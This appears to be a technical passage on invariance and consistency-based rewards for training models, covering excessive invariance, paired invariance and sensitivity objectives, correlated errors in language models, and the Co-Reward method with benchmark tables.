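Training for invariance can make a model more likely to keep its answer when the correct answer has changed. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) reported that classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes were more vulnerable to this error than classifiers without that training. Tramèr and colleagues explain that if training enforces the same prediction for every change up to a certain size, and a smaller change can alter an image's correct label, then training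 enforces a wrong prediction on some of the altered images. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, and overly invariant models still answered 3.

They also tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87 per cent of test digits, its prediction was certain to match the original label even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered 100 digits within that limit. The classifier's predictions matched the original labels 96 per cent of the time but matched people's labels for the altered digits only 63 per cent of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, its predictions matched people's labels 12 per cent of the time. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it assumed that the alterations hadn't changed the correct labels. An invariance reward makes the same assumption, so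 it would have counted the 96 per cent agreement with the original labels as success.

Training against larger pixel changes further lowered the agreement with people. Adding small rotations and shifts, which don't change which digit an image shows, raised it, but models trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended model.

Later work has found similar problems in models that combine images and text. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, often completed its task despite a wrong instruction. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests for both kinds of error in models that score how well a caption fits an image. The score should stay steady when the caption is paraphrased and fall when replacing one word makes it wrong.

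### Pairing invariance with sensitivity

A developer can train for both properties as well as test for them. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained for both in *What to Ignore, What to React*, using a simulated robot arm that had to put a named object on a plate while other objects lay on the table. They trained OpenVLA and π0.5, the second of which generates movements by gradually removing noise from them. The main signal was a ground-truth reward from the simulator, 1 for completing the task plus small bonuses for grasping the object. They added two terms to this reward, both based on altered camera images.

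For the task-preserving view, a program cut out the robot, the target object and the plate, and pasted them onto an image of an empty table. This removed the distracting objects and changed the background. For the task-altering view, the simulator moved and turned the target object and rendered the scene again. Write o for the original image, o_same and o_alt for the two altered views, l for the instruction and π for the policy's distribution over actions. The two objectives are

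L_inv = E[KL(π(· | o, l) ‖ sg π(· | o_same, l))]

L_sens = −E[min(c, KL(π(· | o, l) ‖ sg π(· | o_alt, l)))]

where sg means that training treats that distribution as fixed. Training minimises L_PPO + αL_inv + βL_sens, with L_PPO as the ordinary PPO loss. L_inv pulls the action distributions for o and o_same together. L_sens pushes those for o and o_alt apart until their divergence reaches the cap c. Without the cap, training could keep increasing the divergence at the expense of the task. Peng and colleagues set α = 1, β = 0.2 and c = 0.8 for OpenVLA, and 4, 4 and 0.08 for π0.5, because the two policies produce divergences of different sizes.

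L_sens specifies that the action should change but not what the new action should be, so the model has to learn the new action from the task reward. An equivariance objective would give more guidance, but someone would have to calculate the right movement for each new position.

Training scenes had one distracting object. The tests introduced new table textures, new lighting, new target positions, or between two and eight distracting objects. Average success rose from 77.9 to 87.0 per cent for OpenVLA and from 46.3 to 62.9 per cent for π0.5. For π0.5, Peng and colleagues also tried each term alone:

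| Training | New textures | New lighting | New target positions | More objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 28.5% | 56.5% | 36.5% | 46.3% |
| PPO + L_inv | 72.9% | 44.6% | 67.9% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| PPO + L_sens | 64.0% | 33.5% | 53.3% | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| PPO + both | 80.2% | 51.7% | 69.4% | 50.2% | 62.9% |

Invariance produced most of the gain. Adding sensitivity contributed another 4 points on average, mainly under new textures and lighting. Sensitivity alone did not improve success with new target positions, even though the target moved in its training views. Success there fell by 3 points, which is within sampling error for success rates measured over 384 test episodes each.

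In another experiment, the task-preserving view showed the same scene from a different camera angle. After training on rotations of up to 20 degrees, π0.5 succeeded 32.9 per cent of the time at 28 degrees, compared with 20.6 per cent with PPO alone. Within the training range, the two methods performed about equally well.

These comparisons don't show how much the KL terms contributed, because Peng and colleagues did not test PPO with the task-preserving images added as ordinary training data. Li and colleagues' results with paraphrased instructions suggest that augmentation could account for part of the gain. The experiments also took place entirely in a simulator, which supplied exact outlines of every object.

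Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *See Less, See Right*, had already used a similar pair of objectives for multiple-choice questions about charts. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, edited the code that drew each chart. One edit removed whatever the question didn't need, and the other removed the evidence for the answer. On CharXiv, a chart benchmark, the trained model scored as follows:

| Training | CharXiv accuracy |
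|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.3% |
| GRPO + consistency term | 47.2% |
| GRPO + separation term | 47.7% |
| Both terms at once | 46.4% |
| Separation, then consistency | 46.8% |
| Consistency, then separation | 49.4% |

Here the terms worked best in sequence, but Peng and colleagues gained from using both at once, so the best schedule may depend on the task. The quality of the views also mattered. When random masks over 60 per cent of the image replaced the code edits, accuracy was 44.8 per cent, barely above GRPO alone. The consistency term in *See Less, See Right* applied only to answers known to be correct, a safeguard that requires an answer key.

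*CPPO* (2026) applies a similar contrast to individual tokens. It compares the model's token probabilities on the original image with those on an information-preserving copy and an information-removing copy, but only for tokens that depend on the image.

Rewarding sensitivity too strongly can also reduce accuracy. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) masks much of an image and rewards a large divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the mask. Giving this term a weight of 0.02 raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 47.9 to 49.9 per cent, but a weight of 0.04 reduced it to 34.4 per cent.

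### How strong a transformation should be

If rotating images by one degree never changes the model's answers, the rotation is too weak to be useful, because the rotated views add no information beyond ordinary voting. If a transformation is too strong, the expected relation between the answers fails for too many pairs. The safe limit also varies between inputs, as ε\*(x) does for digits. For example, a blur that leaves a stop sign readable can make a price tag illegible.

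The difficulty of a transformation for the model also depends on the type of image. On a rotation task in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.7 per cent with photographs but 76.5 per cent with symbolic sketches. On a scaling task, the scores were 99.8 and 82.6 per cent. A rotation that is too easy to be useful on photographs may still expose errors on sketches, so each type of image needs its own transformation settings.

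A small trial can find a reasonable strength. Suppose a developer tries three crops and audits the pairs:

| Share of image removed | Pairs with different model answers | Broken pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0% |
| 30% | 15% | 2% |
| 60% | 40% | 25% |

The 30 per cent crop is the best choice. At least 13 of its 15 points of disagreement must come from mistakes, and a filter may remove some of the pairs in which the crop changed the correct answer. The 10 per cent crop produces little disagreement to train on. With the 60 per cent crop, as many as 25 of the 40 points of disagreement could be correct responses to a changed picture.

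Even a slight mismatch can matter in tasks with many steps. For continuous control, *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Lan, 2026) proves a bound on how much such a mismatch can change the best achievable long-run reward. The bound grows as later rewards are given more weight.

A task-altering view must alter the input enough to change the answer, but the strongest alteration isn't the best. In experiments on perception-aware policy optimization, masking 60 to 80 per cent of the image worked best. Blacking out the whole image worked less well, because the model could then satisfy the sensitivity term by reacting to whether a picture was present, regardless of what it showed.

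## Checking before training that agreement indicates correctness

A consistency reward treats matching answers as correct. How often they are correct depends on the model's accuracy and on how often its mistakes coincide. A developer can estimate both from a few hundred labelled questions before training.

### The probability that an agreed answer is right

Let a be the probability that the model answers both views of a question correctly, b the probability that it gets both wrong, and c the probability that the two answers match when both are wrong. Under an invariance reward, the views agree either because both are right or because both are wrong in the same way, so

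P(correct | agree) = a / (a + bc)

Suppose the model answers each view correctly with probability 0.6 and its errors on the two views are independent. Then both answers are right with probability a = 0.6² = 0.36 and both are wrong with probability b = 0.4² = 0.16. If the errors spread evenly over four wrong answers, two wrong answers match with probability c = 1/4. The model then agrees on a wrong answer with probability bc = 0.04, and an agreed answer is right 90 per cent of the time. If all errors fall on one wrong answer, as they must on a yes-no question, c = 1 and an agreed answer is right 69 per cent of the time. If the model always makes the same mistake on both views, a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and c = 1, so an agreed answer is right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than a single answer.

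| Accuracy on each view | Errors on the two views | Views agree | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Independent, four wrong answers | 40% | 90% |
| 0.6 | Independent, one wrong answer | 52% | 69% |
| 0.6 | Always the same | 100% | 60% |
| 0.3 | Independent, four wrong answers | 21% | 42% |
| 0.3 | Independent, one wrong answer | 58% | 16% |

At an accuracy of 0.6, agreement becomes more common but less reliable down the table, so a high agreement rate alone doesn't show that agreed answers are likely to be correct. In the last row, an agreed answer is correct only about half as often as a single answer.

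Suppose a model answers two versions of a question, each with accuracy p and independent errors, and two wrong answers match with probability c. The odds that an agreed answer is right are then (p/(1 − p))²/c, so agreement improves on a single answer only if p/(1 − p) is greater than c. Accuracy must exceed 50 per cent if there is one possible wrong answer, but only 20 per cent if there are four equally likely ones. Agreement can therefore be useful with a weaker model on problems with open numerical answers than on yes-no questions.

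Average accuracy can also mislead. A model that answers yes-no questions with 90 per cent accuracy on an easy half and 30 per cent on a hard half averages 60 per cent. If its answers to two views of any given question are independent, an agreed answer is right 99 per cent of the time on the easy half, 16 per cent on the hard half and 64 per cent overall. With 60 per cent accuracy on every question, the overall figure would be 69 per cent. It is lower here because both views are likely to be wrong on the same hard questions.

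### What the theory assumes

Blum and Mitchell proved that co-training works under certain conditions. In their experiment, the two views of a web page were the words on it and the words in links to it. They assume that each view alone is enough to determine the label, and that the views are independent given the label. For example, among pages of one class, the words on a page must carry no information about the words in the links. Training also needs a starting classifier that does somewhat better than chance.

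Under these assumptions, the first classifier's mistakes act as random noise in the labels used to train the second. Suppose the first classifier labels 20 per cent of pages wrongly. Within each class, those mistakes are independent of the link words, so no rule based on link words can reproduce them. The rule that best predicts the noisy labels is therefore the true one, and a learner with enough unlabelled pages can find it.

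Two paraphrases given to one model usually violate the independence assumption. The same weights process both wordings, so a model that leaves out the lost wage in Sam's problem will probably leave it out in the contractor's version too. The pseudo-labels then contain systematic errors, which the model can learn to reproduce from the second view.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, showed how disagreement can bound error. The idea is simplest with two classes and classifiers that err equally often on each. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability

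d = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

Subtracting e₁ from the disagreement rate leaves e₂(1 − 2e₁), which cannot be negative when e₁ is at most one half. The error rate e₁ is therefore no greater than the disagreement rate, which a developer can measure without labels. If both classifiers have the same error rate and disagree on 18 per cent of inputs, each has an error rate of 10 per cent.

The error rate could also be 90 per cent, because two classifiers that reverse nearly every label disagree just as often. The general theorem allows more than two classes and classifiers that abstain, but it too identifies the classes only up to a relabelling. It must also exclude classifiers that give every input the same label, since they never disagree. Most importantly, it requires independence, because a model that makes the same mistakes on both views never disagrees with itself, whatever its error rate.

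Wei, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, replaced independence with a condition called expansion. Two inputs are neighbours if some transformed copy of one is also a transformed copy of the other. Let V be a set of inputs in class i, N(V) the set of all their neighbours, and P_i the share of the class that a set covers. Expansion by a factor k means that

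P_i(N(V)) ≥ min(k P_i(V), 1)

for every V that is no larger than the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. The theorem requires that share to be below one third and k to be above 3. Let μ be the share of inputs whose correct label changes under some allowed transformation. A classifier that fits the pseudo-labels while staying consistent across transformations then has an error rate of at most

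(2/(k − 1)) × (pseudo-label error) + (2k/(k − 1)) × μ

where k may not exceed 1 divided by the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels. With 20 per cent of pseudo-labels wrong in every class, k = 5 and μ = 0, the bound is 10 per cent. Training can halve the error because a small pocket of mistakes has many correctly labelled neighbours. The classifier cannot keep those mistakes without either contradicting the neighbours or mislabelling them too.

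This argument suits images better than word problems. Crops and colour changes may connect photographs of different dogs through a chain of similar pictures, but rewordings of Sam's problem are neighbours only of one another. If V contains every wording of a few problems, N(V) is no larger than V, so k is 1 and the condition fails. Consistency can correct a mistake the model makes on a minority of wordings, but not one it makes on all of them.

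### How often errors coincide

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how often a model's mistakes persist when a question is reworded. They gave 13 models several checked paraphrases of each question and turned off random sampling, so that only the wording could change the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, got 9 per cent of questions wrong on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 59.8 per cent of those questions. On the harder MATH-500, it did so for only 25 per cent of the questions it first got wrong. The other 75 per cent stayed wrong on every wording, although this figure comes from just 36 questions.

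When a model gets every wording of a question wrong, the mistakes do less harm if the wrong answers differ, because the reward is then zero. Faghih and colleagues sorted LLaMA-3-8B's answers on MATH-500 into right and wrong, and found that on the average question, 91.7 per cent of wordings fell into the more common category. When they compared the numerical answers themselves, the most common one accounted for only 60 per cent of wordings. The model often got every wording wrong but gave different wrong answers, which makes b large and c smaller.

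Multiple-choice questions offer few options, so wrong answers can agree more easily. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 members of a graduate computer-science class, who each wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers per question. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 40 to 56). At the same level of agreement, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong 28 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Ding did not test models trained to reason at length, so the exact rates may not apply to newer systems.

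Changing the prompt often failed to remove these errors. On 28 per cent of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confidently wrong answer to every student who tried the question, though typically only two or three did. Reordering the answer options had more effect. GPT-4.1-mini's majority vote stayed with the same option through two reorderings on only 35 per cent of 48 questions. Some of its agreement had come from a bias towards particular positions, which a reward based on reordering would penalise but a vote over repeated samples would not.

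Taking more samples helps little when the samples share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two draws from the same model on rough numerical estimates. By the formula for averaging correlated errors, 30 such draws are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), voting accuracy converges, as the number of samples grows, to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

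Checking answers against a second model helps, but less than one might expect from a separately developed model, because different models often make the same errors. In the estimation study, errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another set with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

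Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting selects the most common answer even when it is wrong.

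Prompting a model to use different solution methods is another way to try to keep its attempts from sharing the same errors. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested this on 50 olympiad-level problems with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. With eight attempts per problem, all using one standard prompt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three mixtures of prompts, which told it, for example, to start with small cases or work backwards, it solved 40, 40 and 38. The alternative strategies were less accurate on their own, so any gain from variety had to make up for that.

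### Why consistency cannot identify the truth

The true answer to a question stays consistent when the question is reworded, but other answers may be just as consistent, such as the most common one on the internet or the one a user seems to want. Research on the internal activations of language models has shown this problem precisely.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way to look for truth in a model's activations without labels. They turn each yes-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and record the model's activations on both. They normalise the two groups of activations separately, to remove the difference that the words "yes" and "no" make. A probe, here a small linear classifier, then maps each set of activations to a probability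 p that the text is true. CCS trains the probe to minimise the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term prevents the probe from making the first zero by giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe's answers were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly.

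Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. Let h be any yes-no property of the question, with value 1 or 0, such as whether the question mentions a number. A probe that outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is 0. A probe that detects numbers therefore scores as well as a perfect detector of truth.

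Restricting CCS to a linear probe rules out some alternatives to truth, but the probe can still learn a more prominent feature instead. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by adding distractions to the prompts. When they attached one of two irrelevant words at random, the probe often learned which word was present. When they added a character's opinion of a film review, it often learned the opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A consistency reward has even less protection against such features, since training on it can change the whole model.

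*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) adds a stronger requirement. It searches for a set of labels that a model can predict from one another, by maximising

α Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two solutions marked correct even though their final answers differ. Fine-tuning on the labels it found worked about as well as fine-tuning on true labels for judging GSM8K solutions and for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The method failed when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model made that preference stand out. It recovers concepts that are already prominent in the model. Whether correctness is the most prominent concept for a new set of questions is something a developer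 can find out only with labels.

### A labelled test before training

The test needs a random sample from the questions intended for training, say 300, with answers that people have checked. An easier public benchmark won't do, because the risk is greatest on hard questions. The developer runs the starting model on both views with the prompts, number of rollouts and answer-matching program that training will use. If the reward compares majority answers, the test should compare majority answers too. Suppose the results are as follows:

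| Result on the two views | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 168 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 42 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 48 |
| Only the original right | 22 |
| Only the rewording right | 20 |

The two views give the same answer on 210 of 300 questions (70 per cent). Of these agreed answers, 168 (80 per cent) are right, compared with 63 per cent of answers on either view alone. Both answers are wrong on 90 questions and match on 42 of these, so c is 0.47. A developer who measured only accuracy and c, and assumed independence, would have calculated from the formula that 86 per cent of agreed answers were right.

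The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, shows how precise the 80 per cent is. For a proportion p̂ measured on n questions, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Here p̂ = 0.8 and n = 210, the number of agreed questions. The centre is 0.795 and the half-width 0.054, which gives an interval of 74 to 85 per cent. Agreement is clearly informative in this sample, but as many as a quarter of the agreed answers could be wrong.

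Extra rewordings do not increase the sample size n. If a question has five wordings, they make ten pairs, but a question that misleads the model can affect all ten. The developer should draw whole questions at random with replacement, recompute the percentage each time, and take the middle 95 per cent of the results as the confidence interval. Ding used this kind of resampling to check the main findings, because several students had worked on the same questions.

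The developer should also split the results by difficulty or topic. If the sample contained 30 agreed answers to hard questions and only 9 were right, the interval for that group would be 17 to 48 per cent. Agreed answers in that group would usually be shared mistakes, even though the overall figure is 80 per cent. The developer could leave such questions out of training or pay to have them answered.

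Someone should then read the 42 shared mistakes one by one. Some may come from a faulty question or answer key. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) describes questions on which every model tested chose the same wrong answer across paraphrases, and interprets this as a sign of ambiguity. Giving the questions to other models helps sort the remaining mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often two models share a wrong answer with how often other models' wrong answers to that question coincide. A wrong answer chosen by most models suggests a tempting option or an incorrect key, while one chosen only by the model about to be trained suggests a fault in that model.

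The developer can then try a second transformation on the same 300 questions. If reordering the options produces disagreement on 25 of the 42 shared mistakes and only 5 of the 168 correct agreements, 163 of the 180 answers that still agree are right, or 91 per cent. A transformation that removes right and wrong agreements in equal proportion leaves the figure at 80 per cent and makes the reward rarer. Because the developer used these questions to choose the transformation, they need a fresh labelled sample to confirm the gain.

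These checks are still needed when a model's outputs are varied. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models with few examples, wrong labels or rewards that used no labels. The Llama models produced more varied outputs but generalised worse. A model was more likely to succeed if its reasoning supported its final answers before training. Some of the 168 correct agreements are therefore worth reading too, to see whether the working leads to the answer.

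No percentage guarantees success or failure. Zuo and colleagues' model improved on AIME even though most of its initial majority answers were wrong. The test also measures only the starting model, and the model's pseudo-labels will change during training. For this reason, He and colleagues propose a short trial run that measures how soon the model collapses.

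## Rewards from agreement across reworded questions

Even if a labelled test shows that matching answers are usually correct, the developer has to decide how answers to one wording should affect training on the other. Co-rewarding, the method that paired Sam's problem with the contractor's, uses the majority answer to each wording as the pseudo-label for the other. Zhang and colleagues first published it in 2025 under the title *Co-Reward*. In a later revision, they call this version I and add versions II and III, in which a slowly changing copy of the model supplies the labels.

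### Who writes the rewordings

Before training starts, the open language model Qwen3-32B writes one rewording of every training question. The prompt specifies different words and a different real-world setting, but the same mathematics and final answer. For example, the equation 1/2 + 1/x = 5/6 becomes a question about two pipes filling a tank. A rewording can therefore change a question's difficulty.

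The models that Zhang and colleagues trained have at most 8 billion parameters, so the rewriter is at least four times as large. The method needs no answer key, but it does rely on a stronger model. They also tried smaller rewriters on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, and trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the results:

| Rewriter | Successful rewordings | MATH500 | GSM8K |
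|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7,498 | 81.2% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,477 | 79.2% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,060 | 78.2% | 87.4% |

The smallest rewriter produced far fewer usable questions, which probably explains much of its lower score. With the 8-billion-parameter rewriter, accuracy on MATH500 was slightly below the 79.8 per cent achieved with an ordinary majority-vote reward and no rewordings.

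### The three versions

Write x for the original question and x′ for its rewording. In version I, the policy produces G rollouts on each, y_1, …, y_G and y′_1, …, y′_G. Let v be the most frequent answer to x and v′ the most frequent answer to x′. The rewards are

r_i = 1[ans(y_i) = v′]

r′_i = 1[ans(y′_i) = v]

where ans(y) is the final answer in rollout y. GRPO then computes the advantages A_i and A′_i with its usual formula, taking the mean and standard deviation separately for each wording. Training maximises the sum of the two GRPO objectives, one for x and one for x′, each with the usual clipping and KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues use G = 8 and β = 0.005.

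Version II drops the rewording. A second copy of the model, the *teacher*, answers the original question eight times, and its most frequent answer ṽ becomes the pseudo-label:

r_i = 1[ans(y_i) = ṽ]

After each step k, the teacher's weights θ̃ move slightly towards the policy's weights θ:

θ̃_k = α_k θ̃_(k−1) + (1 − α_k) θ_k

The value of α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher moves 1 per cent of the way towards the policy at the first step and 0.01 per cent at the last. Because these updates are small, a sudden change in the policy has little immediate effect on the labels. If the cosine schedule covers a run of 300 steps, the starting model still accounts for about 22 per cent of the teacher's weights at the end.

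Version III uses both ideas. The teacher answers x and x′, and its vote on each wording labels the policy's rollouts on the other:

r_i = 1[ans(y_i) = ṽ′]

r′_i = 1[ans(y′_i) = ṽ]

| Version | Source of the label for rollouts on x | Rollouts per original question | Uses transformed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The policy's vote on x′ | 16 | Yes |
| II | The teacher's vote on x | 16 | No |
| III | The teacher's vote on x′ | 32 | Yes |

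Version II is thus a majority-vote reward with a slower labeller, and its results are not evidence about input transformations.

### When the two votes disagree

Suppose the policy answers the original question with 12 five times and 15 three times. On the rewording it answers 15 five times and 12 three times. In version I, the label for the original side is 15. Three of the eight rollouts get a reward of 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484:

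| Answer to the original | Rollouts | Advantage with the rewording's vote | Advantage with the original's own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| 15 | 3 | +1.29 | −1.29 |

For the reworded question the label is 12, and the three rollouts that give it each get +1.29. Training therefore pushes the model's answers to each wording towards the answer it prefers on the other. If each wording used its own vote, the model would become more certain of 12 for the original and of 15 for the rewording, although the two questions have the same answer.

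Cross-labelling doesn't determine which answer is right. If both sides shift at about the same rate, each approaches even odds between 12 and 15, and a vote among eight rollouts becomes nearly random. Once both votes happen to favour the same answer, training reinforces that answer on both sides. What the model learns from other questions may favour the correct answer, but chance may also decide the outcome.

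Swapping the labels also doesn't make more of them correct, because each vote still labels one group of rollouts. In the earlier example of a labelled test, the model got 190 of the 300 original questions right and 188 of the rewordings, so 63 per cent of the labels would be correct with or without the swap. When the model gets only one wording of a question right, the swap gives the correct label to the wording it got wrong, where it can raise the probability of a minority of correct rollouts, and the wrong label to the wording it got right. Any advantage over ordinary voting on the same two sets of questions must therefore come from how the votes change as training continues.

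The swap has no effect when both votes agree. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but 12 wins by five to three on the original question and by six to two on the rewording. The pseudo-label is then 12 for both, and the three correct rollouts on the original get −1.29 each, as they would with a vote on that question alone. In the labelled test, the votes agreed on 210 of the 300 questions, including 42 on which both were wrong.

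He and colleagues summarise the method with a different formula, which adds the two votes together:

r_i = 1[ans(y_i) = v] + 1[ans(y_i) = v′]

In the example with 12 and 15, every rollout would get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0, so the question would not change the model. If some rollouts gave a third answer, training would make that answer less likely without favouring 12 or 15. If the votes agreed, the rewards would be 2 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation would produce the same advantages as a single vote. Summing the rewards is more cautious than cross-labelling because it avoids penalising a correct majority for a mistake on the other wording, but it also loses the chance to correct a wrong majority. The results below are for cross-labelling, not for the sum.

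### Results after training on MATH

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on the MATH questions without their answers, and trained comparison models with majority-vote and ground-truth rewards. To separate the effect of cross-labelling from that of the extra questions, they also trained on the originals and rewordings together, with each wording labelled by its own vote. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base:

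| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Majority vote, originals | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Majority vote, rewordings | 79.2% | 91.5% | 50.8% | 14.2% |
| Majority vote, both sets | 80.2% | 93.5% | 49.7% | 15.6% |
| Version I | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Version II | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |

On MATH500, version I scored 1.4 points below ground-truth training, which reached 82.6 per cent, and 1.4 points above majority voting on the originals, a difference of seven questions out of 500. On AIME24, it scored slightly below majority voting, by less than a quarter of a question out of 30.

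Most of version I's advantage on GSM8K came from training on more questions. It scored 3.9 points above majority voting on the original questions alone, and training on the original and reworded questions with separate votes produced 3.7 of those points. Cross-labelling added the other 0.2 points, or about three questions out of 1,319. On MATH500, cross-labelling added one point over separate votes, or only five questions.

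On MATH500, version I beat majority voting on the original questions for all six models trained on MATH, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. This pattern is better evidence than any one of the differences. If the two methods were equally good, it would happen by chance about one time in 64. The extra questions could still account for some of the advantage, since the comparison with separate votes on both sets covers only two of the models. Version I also did worse than majority voting when Qwen3-4B-Base trained on Open-RS, a set of 7,000 questions, scoring 72.8 per cent on MATH500 compared with 76.0.

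Version I may also make a model's answers less varied. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 83 AMC questions themselves, as in TTRL. Version I raised its average accuracy from 17.3 to 45.8 per cent, slightly above the 44.4 per cent from majority voting. But when they gave the model 64 attempts at each question, it solved 61 at least once, compared with 63 before training and 71 after majority-vote training. This matters if a program will later check many attempts and keep a correct one.

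### Voting accuracy over time

The clearest difference appears later in training. Zhang and colleagues tracked how often the vote was correct for three Qwen models trained on MATH. With a majority-vote reward, voting accuracy peaked early and then fell sharply, especially on questions above the easiest of the five difficulty levels, because the models learned to agree on wrong answers. With version I, accuracy remained stable on both the original and reworded questions and ended higher than with any majority-vote variant.

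The benchmark scores partly hide this difference because the majority-voting scores were measured before the collapse, at least where the two can be compared. For Qwen3-4B-Base trained with majority voting on DAPO-14k, a larger set of about 14,100 questions, the published MATH500 score is 73.4 per cent, but the model scored 2.8 per cent after the collapse. A developer who relies on majority voting therefore needs a way to know when to stop training. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 labelled questions to monitor their runs.

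Version I was not stable everywhere. It collapsed on DAPO-14k, and its scores there were no better overall than those of majority voting:

| Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO-14k | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Version I | 78.4% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 11.9% |
| Version II with a frozen teacher | 78.0% | 88.4% | 51.7% | 15.9% |
| Version II | 80.6% | 94.0% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
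| Version III | 81.6% | 92.3% | 53.8% | 17.7% |
| Ground truth | 86.6% | 87.2% | 61.8% | 24.6% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewordings of DAPO-14k were too similar to the originals. According to ratings they obtained from a larger language model, rewording increased sentence complexity by 9 per cent on MATH but only 4 per cent on DAPO-14k. This fits the principle that weak transformations provide little new information. But the two datasets differ in other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by rewording DAPO-14k more heavily.

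Versions II and III remained more useful on this set. With a frozen teacher, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels for Qwen3-4B-Base stayed at around 25 per cent, while with the slowly updated teacher it rose steadily. Adding the rewordings in version III raised scores by about one point on MATH500 and AIME24 but lowered them on GSM8K and AMC. For DAPO-14k, most of the improvement over majority voting therefore came from the slowly updated teacher rather than the reworded questions.

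Training with ground-truth answers scored much higher on the three harder tests, including by about 7 points on AIME24.

### The Llama results

Qwen's base models improve under many kinds of reward, so results from another family are useful. Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to follow instructions:

| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on MATH | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME24 |
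|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.2% | 65.7% | 3.8% |
| Majority vote, originals | 46.8% | 78.8% | 9.3% |
| Majority vote, both sets | 48.0% | 80.5% | 9.7% |
| Version I | 50.2% | 79.5% | 10.0% |
| Version III | 51.6% | 79.9% | 10.4% |
| Ground truth | 47.0% | 77.9% | 11.7% |

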